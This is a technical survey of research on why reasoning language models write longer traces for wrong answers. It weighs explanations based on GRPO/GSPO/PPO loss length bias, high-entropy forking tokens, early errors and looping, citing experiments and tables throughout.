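GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) is a 2025 method designed to make training more stable, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It replaces the token ratios w with one ratio for the whole answer:

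$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The exponent keeps the ratio on a similar scale for short and long answers. But it brings the factor 1/|o| back into the gradient, so in on-policy training GSPO gives each answer the same weight as GRPO does.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the length bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each update. Clipping upsets this balance in GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of single tokens and so discards many more tokens. Developers usually set the upper clipping limit further from 1 than the lower one. Right answers reach the upper limit as their probability rises, and wrong answers reach the lower limit as theirs falls, so clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers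 then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

Liu, Yin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, and changed only the loss function. GRPO made its answers longer, while GSPO made them steadily shorter. Multiplying each answer's GSPO loss by its length, which cancels the bias, prevented the decline. In two text models, this correction raised the average length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and from 6,757 to 11,014. Answers also grew longer, even under GSPO, when the researchers added a set of harder mathematics questions to the training data.

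The same factor can therefore lengthen or shorten a model's answers overall, depending on whether wrong or right answers dominate the updates. In either case, it should make wrong answers longer than right ones. The GSPO experiments offer only weak evidence about this gap, because their reported lengths are averaged over right and wrong answers together.

### Training on right answers, wrong answers or both

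If the bias comes from how GRPO penalizes wrong answers, a model that never trains on wrong answers should not learn to lengthen them. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL in Name Only* with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with a simpler method that can raise the probability of the model's right answers, lower that of its wrong answers, or do both.

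When the model trained with GRPO, or with the simpler method on both right and wrong answers, its wrong answers on the test puzzles first became shorter and then much longer, while its right answers lengthened only slightly. When it trained on right answers alone, its right and wrong answers stayed about equally long. Training on wrong answers alone failed, with an accuracy of zero on Countdown.

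The penalty on wrong answers seems to be necessary for the gap in this setting, but two problems weaken the case that dividing by length causes it. First, the models trained on both right and wrong answers solved more puzzles (71% for GRPO and 66% for the simpler method, against 54% for right answers alone), so the puzzles they still failed were probably harder on average. Second, Samineni and colleagues blame the length scaling, but the gradient they give for the simpler method weights wrong answers by a constant and doesn't divide by length. If their code matches that formula, wrong answers grew longer without the division.

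Mu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They computed the advantages as usual, then dropped either the right or the wrong answers before each update. Training on wrong answers alone worked well here, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 35.0%. Training on right answers alone raised it to 34.0%, and training on both raised it to 36.4%.

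They did not report answer lengths for each kind of training, but they tested the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer instead of 32,768. A model that writes more should lose more accuracy under the tighter limit. The table gives the smaller model's drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wrong answers only | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 3.75 | 2.41 |
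| Dr. GRPO, wrong answers only | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Dr. GRPO, right answers only | 3.70 | 2.56 |

Training on wrong answers left the model more dependent on long answers, as the length-bias view predicts. But most of the difference remained with Dr. GRPO, shrinking from 1.5 points to 1.2 on AIME 2024 and from 2.4 to 1.7 on the AMC, an easier competition. Mu and colleagues instead take these losses as a sign that right answers help a model fit its training conditions, which included the same limit of 8,192 tokens. If the losses do reflect length, something other than the division makes models write more when they train on their mistakes.

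### PPO and the decision to stop

Fatemi and colleagues analyse how PPO could lengthen wrong answers. In PPO, tokens in the same answer can have different advantages. A parameter λ, commonly 0.95, controls how far the final reward spreads back through the answer. If the value model's predictions change little from token to token, the last token gets nearly the full penalty for a wrong answer, the token before it gets 95% of that, and so on. The penalties add up to about 1/(1 − λ) times the last token's penalty, or 20 times when λ is 0.95, however long the answer is.

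They then divide this sum by the answer's length T, as PPO code usually does:

$$L_{\text{avg}}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

Here R is the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before it. If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.0025 for a 4,000-token answer, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For right answers, the sign reverses, so shorter ones have a lower loss. Without the division by T, the total would be 10 for both wrong answers. This result describes the same bias that Liu and colleagues found in PPO code, so it isn't a separate cause.

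A second theorem in the paper describes a cause of lengthening that does not depend on the division. Every finished answer ends with a stop token. If the answer is wrong, its advantage is negative, and the update makes the stop token less likely at that point, so the model is more likely to keep writing. Fatemi and colleagues state this for GRPO, but the same reasoning applies to PPO, where the penalty is greatest near the end of the answer.

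However, their proof covers only one answer, with all the earlier tokens held fixed. Other answers may continue past the same point and still be wrong, and their negative advantages make continuing less likely. In on-policy training without the division by length, the pushes towards continuing and towards stopping cancel on average unless continuing gives a better chance of a right answer. The division prevents this cancellation because it gives longer answers less weight.

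The stop token could thus explain lengthening under Dr. GRPO if extra checking sometimes corrects a wrong answer. The model would learn to keep checking when its current answer looks doubtful, and it would produce long wrong answers on questions where checking doesn't help. The extra length would then come from the reward, so fixing the loss would not remove it.

Fatemi and colleagues' experiments show how much a model's success rate affects whether its answers grow or shrink. They trained a small distilled model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it always failed, and its answers grew longer as the loss fell. When they used GRPO on four such problems, all the advantages were zero, so only the penalty for moving away from the reference model remained, and the answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. On competition problems that the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time, both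 methods raised accuracy and shortened the answers.

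## The view that forking tokens link length to uncertainty

Devic and colleagues favour the view that traces grow at forking tokens, where several continuations are plausible. On this view, a model that is uncertain about a question passes through more of these tokens, and each one adds more reasoning. The explanation doesn't depend on GRPO's division by length, and difficulty matters only because hard questions leave the model uncertain more often.

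### Forks that change the answer

The term "forking token" comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024). It refers to a token where the model could have written another likely token that would have led to a very different outcome.

The researchers looked for forking tokens in the answers of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models, on seven tasks with 30 questions each. The model wrote one answer to each question. At every token of that answer, the researchers substituted each alternative token that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and had the model finish the text 30 times. A second model extracted the final answers. This gave a distribution of final answers for each position, and the researchers used a statistical test to look for positions where the distribution changed abruptly.

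One question required the name of an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. GPT-3.5 then wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, and nearly every continuation from there ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Other forks occurred at unremarkable tokens. In one arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model next wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

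Forks of this kind were not common. At least one abrupt change appeared in 27% of answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 43% on MMLU. The share was highest, at 63%, on a task of joining the last letters of names, and zero on a puzzle about coin flips.

This definition does not use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token but not whether the options lead to different answers. However, the resampling took about a million tokens per question, whereas entropy can be calculated from the model's probabilities with almost no extra computation. Later work on reasoning models therefore used entropy as a substitute.

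### A small share of undecided positions

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured next-token entropy at more than a million positions in traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for two years of AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions, which corresponds to roughly 99.9% certainty about the next token. Only 20% of positions exceeded 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same lopsided distribution in two large collections of worked mathematics solutions.

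The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect one step to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues concluded that high-entropy tokens set the direction of the reasoning and the rest follow that direction. They called the top 20% by entropy forking tokens.

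Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and makes the choice of token more random, while one below 1 makes the most likely token more likely to be chosen. They set one temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest, and varied each while holding the other at 1.

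Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced accuracy on the AIME problems much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense. Some randomness at forks therefore helps the model, which makes sense if several continuations there can work. But the experiment measured accuracy, not length, and it does not show that wrong answers contain more forks.

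### Training on the forks alone

Wang and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning works mainly by changing what a model does at forks. They trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics questions with DAPO. One version of each model learned from every token, and another learned only from the highest-entropy 20% of tokens in each batch. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

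| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Tokens per answer, all tokens | Tokens per answer, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on only a fifth of the tokens did not harm the smallest model and helped the two larger ones. The smallest model's accuracy fell sharply when it was trained only on the other 80%.

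Answers also became 24% to 61% longer when training used only the forking tokens. This connects forking tokens to length, but not yet to wrong answers, because the lengths are averages over right and wrong answers, and accuracy rose along with length.

### Positions and words

Wang and colleagues define entropy as a property of a position in a trace. It measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, so the same word can have high entropy in one sentence and low entropy in another. Their training experiment selects individual positions rather than particular words.

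Devic and colleagues cite this work but define forking tokens by their average entropy. If the average across all occurrences of a token such as "maybe" is high, they count every "maybe" as a forking token. Wang and colleagues had used similar averages, but only to describe which words tend to appear at forks.

The two definitions can disagree, as they do on a physics question that Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5. The right answer was 8.9 m/s², but the model wrote 9.8. Just before the first digit, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, so the entropy was at least 0.99 nats. That is well above the threshold that Wang and colleagues used, and the choice of digit decided the answer. But most nines in a trace belong to numbers that the model is copying or has already worked out, so the average entropy of "9" is probably low, in which case a count of word types would miss this fork.

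Conversely, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARES* that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where they mark an important turn in the reasoning. If "however" has a high average entropy, counting by word type includes these cases, while applying an entropy threshold at each position excludes them.

The choice also affects who can use the signal. Finding high-entropy positions requires the model's probabilities for every trace, while counting words from a list requires them only once, to make the list. But evidence about one kind of fork does not necessarily apply to the other, and the argument that forks link length to uncertainty relies on both kinds.

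### The proposed chain of causes

The argument has four steps:

1. Reasoning post-training raises the entropy at forks, because trying different continuations helps the model find right answers.
2. A model that is undecided about a question reaches or writes more forks.
3. Each fork opens another line of reasoning.
4. The additional lines of reasoning make the trace longer.

Devic and colleagues present the claim about training as a conjecture, based on a measurement by Wang and colleagues. During the DAPO training of Qwen3-14B, 87% of the positions that began in the top fifth by entropy were still in the top fifth at the end. On average, entropy increased most at the positions where it had been highest.

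*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), however, describes a common problem called entropy collapse, in which a model's entropy falls to a very low level during reinforcement learning. It identifies the clipping threshold as one of three factors that affect this collapse. Wang and colleagues credit their higher upper clipping limit with raising entropy at forks, so the increase they found may depend on how they trained the model.

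*What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning at 2,048 positions in mathematics traces. It also finds that training mostly changes the forks, since the 10% of positions with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the total change. But it describes the change as sharpening, meaning the model puts more probability on one continuation.

*BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared models at points where solutions to the same problem diverge. The researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions, merged steps with the same meaning, and arranged the results as trees. At a branch, they gave each model the same opening and two possible continuations, then computed how evenly its preference was split between them. Models trained by reinforcement learning had a stronger preference than distilled models in nearly every case. Some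 comparisons used the same distilled model before and after reinforcement learning, so differences in earlier training cannot explain the result. However, the measure covers only the two given continuations, not everything the model might write.

Devic and colleagues' list of high-entropy words also fits poorly with an increase in entropy. The highest average was 2.32 nats in the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1.45 nats in the reasoning model Skywork-OR1. Of the two words in the top fifty for both models, "considering" averaged 2.05 nats in the chat model and 1.24 in Skywork-OR1, and "sometimes" averaged 2.10 and 1.19. This is not a clean before-and-after comparison, because each model wrote its own traces and Skywork-OR1 does not descend from the chat model.

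Distillation raises another difficulty for this view. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that imitating fixed text lowers entropy at forks by pushing the model towards a single right token at each position. If they are right, length became a useful signal in the distilled models that Devic and colleagues studied while entropy at their forks was falling.

The rest of the argument could hold without the claim about training. A reasoning model might be less uncertain at each fork than a chat model but produce many more forks, and the number of forks could still rise with its uncertainty about the question.

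### Forks in right and wrong answers

There is some evidence that wrong answers contain more forks for their length. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) counted hedging words and "thinking" words such as "alternatively" in the outputs of reasoning models. Both were clearly more frequent in wrong answers than in right ones, even relative to length. The study chose these words by meaning, not by measured entropy, so it supports the claim only for these types of words.

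The evidence from entropy is less clear. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked average entropy through a Qwen2.5 model's answers to GSM8K problems. Entropy fell over the course of both right and wrong answers, and the two groups overlapped, although their averages separated in some stretches. A trace's full uncertainty profile predicted correctness well, but a difference in profile does not necessarily mean more forks.

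Chen and colleagues studied models that handle both images and text, and counted the high-entropy tokens in their answers to easy and hard problems. Right answers had fewer of these tokens than wrong ones and were shorter on easy problems, but had more of them and were longer on hard problems. If the number of these tokens simply measured doubt, right answers should have had fewer at every level of difficulty. On hard problems, some of the additional tokens may be where the model finds the solution.

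None of these studies measures how undecided the model is about the question independently of what it writes. Entropy at forks can't serve as that measure, because forks are themselves defined by high entropy. A better test would measure indecision by how much the model's answers vary over repeated attempts, and check whether traces for the more variable questions contain more forks. Until then, the claim that indecision produces forks is plausible but mostly conjecture.

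### Whether a fork opens a new line of reasoning

With the threshold that Wang and colleagues used, a typical trace of 5,000 tokens has about 1,000 forks. Most of these can't be the start of a new approach to the problem.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with "planning tokens", which it identified by their role in steering a solution. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. But fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and at many of the others, only the wording varied.

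*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example where the model could write either "company" or "company's". Entropy is high at that position, but the reasoning continues in the same way with either word. The paper therefore uses entropy to find candidate positions, then substitutes other tokens and lets the model continue to see whether the choice matters. This is close to the original method of Bigelow and colleagues. Chen and colleagues instead average entropy over several consecutive tokens, because uncertainty about the approach tends to last longer than uncertainty about a single comma. Averages over four to eight tokens identified important points in the reasoning better than single positions did.

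Some forks open new lines of reasoning, but the usual measures also pick up many that don't, so the number of high-entropy tokens is at best a noisy estimate of how many approaches a model tried.

The connection between entropy and length has better support, because researchers have changed entropy and observed the effect. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning* reports training Qwen2.5-7B-Base using GRPO with an added reward for high entropy at every token. Entropy rose and answers became much longer, but accuracy stopped improving. The paper attributes the extra length to wordier routine steps rather than new approaches.

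### Counting forking tokens

Devic and colleagues tested the view more directly by using the number of forking tokens as a confidence signal. They ran two reasoning models, OpenThinker2 and Skywork-OR1, and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on their ten datasets, with a prompt that asked only for an answer. They estimated the entropy at each position from the 30 most likely tokens. For each model and dataset, they listed the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, excluding any that appeared in fewer than 20 responses. A trace's score was the total number of times these 50 tokens appeared in it, and a higher score meant lower confidence.

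This number closely followed trace length in both reasoning models, with a median rank correlation above 0.8 over the ten datasets. The correlation was clearly lower in the chat model. The two signals also predicted correctness about equally well. The table gives their average AUROC over the same datasets. The values for length differ slightly from those in the main experiments because these runs used a higher temperature and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

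| Model | Trace length | Count of 50 forking tokens | Count of the best single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.579 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.724 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.702 |

Forking tokens, like length, are thus a much better signal in the reasoning models than in the chat model. The view predicts this, but the same result would appear if both measures reflected some third property of the trace.

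Devic and colleagues also added the 50 tokens to the count one at a time, starting with the highest entropy. The AUROC rose fairly steadily until it reached about the level of trace length. They conclude that tokens with higher entropy are more useful for predicting errors. The rise is weak evidence for this, because a count based on more tokens is also less affected by chance. The order of the tokens also fits the conclusion poorly. "Maybe" and "perhaps" gave some of the largest gains, but in Skywork-OR1's list for all ten datasets, "Are" and "Could" are among the tokens with the highest entropy, and "maybe" is only 43rd.

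Counting the best single token did nearly as well as measuring the whole trace. In their introduction, Devic and colleagues call it the single highest-entropy token, but they chose it by trying each of the 50 tokens on a dataset and keeping the one with the highest AUROC on that same dataset. The best of 50 scores is partly luck, so the reported values are probably too high. A fair test would choose the token on one set of answers and score it on another.

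The overestimate may be small for OpenThinker2, because the winning word was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. Devic and colleagues also tried a fixed list of six words ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or") on all their 32B models. They chose the list after seeing which single words did best on a set of models that excluded iw-SFT and R1-Distill. Under one of the prompts, the six words had an average AUROC of 0.719 for iw-SFT and 0.679 for R1-Distill, compared with 0.738 and 0.685 for length. In these two models, counts of a few common words therefore predict errors nearly as well as length does, although Althoubi argues that such counts are just length in another form.

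## The view that an early error makes the trace long

On this view, a wrong step near the start makes the trace long because the model's later results don't fit the question. The model then checks its work, tries other methods or starts again until it accepts some answer or runs out of tokens.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The model was asked for the smallest m such that m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². It expanded an expression incorrectly and reached an equation with no solution, although a theorem it had cited guaranteed one. Over the next few lines, it rechecked the theorem and its earlier steps.

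Under the forking-token view, length reflects uncertainty, so an uncertain model should write more even if it has made no mistake. If early errors are the cause instead, a right and a wrong attempt at the same question should be similar up to the error and differ in length only after it. An error at a step where the model was nearly certain should also add as much text as an error at a fork, where it was uncertain.

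The early-error view works only if the model detects the error while writing the trace. An error that leads smoothly to a plausible answer does not prompt the model to keep writing.

### Where the first error falls

Zhu and colleagues looked for where reasoning goes wrong in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on AMC and AIME problems. They split each trace into segments at blank lines and used Gemini 3 Pro to label each segment valid or invalid. People checked the quality of the labels. The researchers counted an error as starting wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one.

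Over 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the wrong traces had only one invalid segment. The text after the error was mostly coherent but built on the mistake. Wrong traces had far more segments than right ones, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the extra text came after the error. Average entropy jumped at the segment where the error began, which suggests that many errors happen at forks and that both views may be partly right.

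The early position of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because position is measured as a share of the trace's length. A mistake at token 1,500 is halfway through a 3,000-token trace but 15% of the way through a 10,000-token trace. Errors in long traces therefore tend to look early, whatever made the traces long.

Zhu and colleagues also returned to the last valid segment of each failed trace and sampled new continuations. In more than 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the model could have solved those problems. In the rest, no continuation succeeded even though the marked error was gone. Either the real mistake came earlier, or the problem was too hard for this small model.

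GUARD, a method for improving accuracy, tries several continuations when entropy jumps at the start of a segment. Late in the trace, it also ends the reasoning when the model is about to write "Wait". On eight benchmarks, GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7B model from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the late cut-off, accuracy was only 53.0%, and the average output grew from 6,700 to 7,900 tokens. Late reconsideration therefore seems to repair few errors. But the experiments had a limit of 10,000 tokens, so the cut-off may have helped simply by making the model answer in time.

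### Continuing from a wrong start

*Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a bad start without using a judge to find the error. The team sampled 128 answers to each problem, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC problems and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model, on AIME problems. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, both across each dataset and among answers to the same problem.

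They then cut wrong answers off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from there. For each opening, they compared the accuracy of the continuations with that of fresh attempts, and counted relative drops of more than 25% or 75%. If fresh attempts succeed 40% of the time, these are success rates below 30% and 10%.

Longer openings produced more large drops in accuracy, but for most wrong answers, a substantial drop had already appeared with the first 20% of the text. If those openings were harmless, continuing from them should have worked about as well as starting again. This is better evidence for early damage than a judge's labels, though a poor choice of method could do the same damage as an error. The test measures accuracy, so it doesn't show that a bad opening makes the rest of the trace longer.

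After reading individual cases, Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the long wrong answers to early mistakes. One of their examples supports this less clearly, because some of the unnecessary text came before the error and gave the model an opportunity to make it. In a geometry problem with the answer 77, DeepScaleR first derived the correct equation for a line. It then derived the equation again, but misread the coordinates of two points and got a different result. It checked its final values against the wrong equation, found that they fit, and answered 76.

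The training results for Re² also support this view. Re² trains a model either to answer or to abandon the attempt and start again. The reward for restarting equals the estimated chance of success from scratch, so the model does better to restart when its current attempt looks less likely to succeed than a new one. The share of restarts rose from 0.5% to over 30% during training. With DAPO, wrong answers became noticeably longer than right ones, and Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the extra length to attempts to patch a flawed start. With Re², right, wrong and abandoned attempts ended up with similar lengths. The similar lengths fit the early-error view, but a model that restarts when in doubt would produce the same result.

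### Backtracking near the end

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied how Qwen3-8B revises its work in 6,000 traces, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with reasoning turned off, then scored every line from 0 to 100 for how strongly that line reconsidered earlier work. They had no human labels to check the scores against. They counted backtracks within 500 words of each other as one burst.

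On the 2024 problems, correct traces had a median length of 5,752 words, and wrong traces had a median of 14,898. At a moderate threshold for backtracking, correct traces contained about 1.9 bursts of two or more backtracks, and wrong traces contained about 4.8.

Longer traces have more room for backtracks, so the researchers also divided each trace into 20 equal parts and compared corresponding parts of right and wrong traces. In the final part, backtracks made up 4–5% of the lines in right traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces therefore contain more late revision even after accounting for length, as expected if the model is still working on a problem it can't solve.

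This comparison controls for length but not difficulty. Most wrong traces come from hard problems, and a model may backtrack more on hard problems even when it solves them. The last twentieth of a correct trace may also be mostly a write-up of a finished solution, which leaves little to revise.

The first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, or roughly 35% and 20% of the respective median lengths. It therefore came later in wrong traces when measured in words, but earlier as a share of length. The positions in Zhu and colleagues' study have the same ambiguity. Early backtracking also doesn't in itself indicate failure, since most right traces contained some.

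### Whether a judge can find the error that mattered

Zhu and colleagues counted a segment as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the right answer. This definition depends on the outcome, because a mistake that the model later corrects does not prevent the right answer. If the trace fails, a judge looking back may blame an early step that the model could still have recovered from.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) analyses 601 wrong traces and reports that early errors typically carry through to the end. The sample has a related limitation: it excludes traces in which the model corrected an early error and answered correctly, so it can't show how often early errors persist.

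Locating the first error is also difficult. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may come well after its source. The instructions for human annotators in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) include a physics example in which step 2 uses the wrong height, but a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. The annotators had to mark step 2 as the first error, even though correcting it alone would not fix the answer.

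The Qwen3-8B trace about 17² also shows that a visible error may not be what makes the final answer wrong. The impossible equation set off a burst of backtracking but did not carry over into the model's final answer, 134. That answer does satisfy the divisibility condition, since 134⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². It is wrong only because 110 also works and is smaller.

Such cases may be common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace depend on each other, found that about 89% of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces played no part in deriving the final answer. Many belonged to lines of reasoning the model had abandoned. These errors may still have made the traces longer.

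### Checking the steps by rule

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the role of the judge by using tasks whose steps a program can check. Qwen3-8B solved logic-grid puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A language model translated each step into a fixed notation. A program then checked whether the step followed from earlier results and whether a correct solution was still reachable.

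The last third of the trace contained 38% of the invalid derivations, so they were not concentrated early. This suggests that mistakes continue throughout a trace. It does not directly contradict Zhu and colleagues, because the figure counts every invalid derivation, including those in traces that ended in right answers. The table shows what happened after an invalid derivation.

| Task | Model never checked it | First later check caught it | First later check passed it |
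|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| 24 Game | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| Planning | 40% | 31% | 29% |

The model therefore did not identify most of its errors. It could still have run into their consequences later, but it did not usually start looking for a mistake immediately after making one. Also, 17.7% of the failed traces contained a complete, correct solution, so an early error can't have prevented success in those cases.

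Other results from the same traces fit the view better. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers had an invalid derivation on the path to them, compared with 1% of right answers. In planning, the figures were 79% and 13%. Li and colleagues also compared attempts that ran out of tokens with attempts at the same question that reached an answer. The median unfinished attempt used about twice as many tokens in dead ends, where no correct solution was reachable (5,065 against 2,588 on the logic puzzles). Part of the difference arises because unfinished attempts are generally longer. But most of the extra dead-end text was steps that were not themselves flawed, much like the coherent but misdirected text that Zhu and colleagues describe.

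### Wrong answers without a long search

In some wrong answers, the model makes an early error but shows little sign of struggling. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked which option Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured as it reasoned about multiple-choice questions with images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the trace and stayed ahead at every later checkpoint. This measure uses the model's own scores for the options, so it doesn't rely on a judge.

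*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives a more extreme case, a trick question about whether to walk or drive. An open-weight model chose the wrong option in 194 of the 204 responses that gave an answer. More text did little to correct the mistake, and the model was still wrong at least 85% of the time with 4,096 tokens for reasoning.

Wrong answers don't always come from visibly flawed reasoning. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no flaw in the reasoning behind 18.7% of wrong answers and at least one flaw in the reasoning behind 67.2% of right answers.

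If errors lengthen a trace only when the model notices them, the gap should be larger on problems where the model can check its results. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's data fit this prediction. The table compares median lengths in words on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024, right / wrong | Ratio | GPQA-Diamond, right / wrong | Ratio |
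|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,752 / 14,898 | 2.6 | 2,220 / 3,468 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1,823 / 11,555 | 6.3 | 1,475 / 5,622 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9,432 / 26,563 | 2.8 | 3,296 / 5,249 | 1.6 |

The ratio is smaller on GPQA for all three models, possibly because a misremembered fact is less likely to conflict with anything than a wrong mathematical result, which can violate a condition in the problem. But the problem sets differ in other ways, including how much their difficulty varies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

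### Traces that repeat themselves

The longest traces may have a more mechanical cause, which is that the model gets stuck in a loop. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open-weight models programming tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Of the traces that reached the limit while still reasoning, 94% ended in a loop, defined as at least three repetitions covering at least 2,000 characters. Of the traces that passed 16,000 tokens but still produced an answer, 99% contained no loop.

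A trace that loops without reaching an answer counts as wrong, so loops can strengthen the link between length and error even when the model isn't searching for a solution. Some of these models might have answered correctly if they had stopped sooner. When Twist and colleagues forced CodeReason-7B to answer after a set number of reasoning tokens, its average accuracy rose by almost 20 percentage points at the best setting.

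An error or dead end may still start the loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops generally begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse, often after the model writes a surge of sentences reflecting on its work. But *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows that a loop doesn't require a mistaken premise. If the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a step back to an earlier point is easy, a model can put too much probability on the easy step and get stuck.

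Pipis and colleagues found that loops are common at low temperature, less common in larger models, and frequent in distilled models even when their teachers rarely loop. Zhu and colleagues studied a small distilled model at a temperature of zero. They describe the text after an error as coherent rather than degenerate, but their results may still overstate how much a larger model writes after a mistake.

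Loops can't explain every long wrong trace. Li and colleagues used temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, and a standard test for repeated text found loops in only 3 of their 11,718 traces. Their limit of 8,192 tokens left less room for loops to develop, but 27% of the attempts at logic puzzles still reached it.

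## Does length predict correctness among answers to the same question?

When a model answers one question sixteen times, the question is equally hard each time, so difficulty can't explain why some traces are longer than others. Their lengths vary because the model picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. If length predicts correctness only because it reflects difficulty, it should have an AUROC of 0.5 among answers to the same question.

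The other three views all predict more than 0.5. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so its length bias acts at this level. One attempt may contain an early error that another avoids. The forking-token view predicts more than 0.5 only if a model's indecision also depends on what it has already written, because its indecision about the question itself should be much the same in every attempt.

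### Questions with the same difficulty rating

Devic and colleagues tried to hold difficulty fixed by grouping questions with similar difficulty ratings. They ran OpenThinker2-32B on 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a mathematics collection whose difficulty levels combine several ratings by GPT-4o. The model solved 86.3% of the problems. Length predicted correctness better than chance at every difficulty level, but less well on the hardest problems.

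Right answers also grew longer from each level to the next, as Bao and colleagues had found with a different measure of difficulty.

However, difficulty still varies within a level. Suppose the model solves half the problems in a level 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, and always writes more on the harder half. By the formula for mixing two kinds of question, length then has an AUROC of 0.70 within the level, even if it doesn't predict which attempts at the same problem are correct. GPT-4o's ratings may also differ from how hard the problems are for OpenThinker2.

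Devic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that another measure of difficulty might match trace length more closely. They suggest expert ratings, the time people need to solve a problem, or the combined results of many language models. This test therefore can't establish their conclusion that length captures something besides difficulty.

### Why the test needs repeated answers

A pooled AUROC compares right and wrong answers across all questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits it into two parts:

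$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. With one answer per question, as in the DeepMath test, λ is zero, so the pooled figure contains no within-question information.

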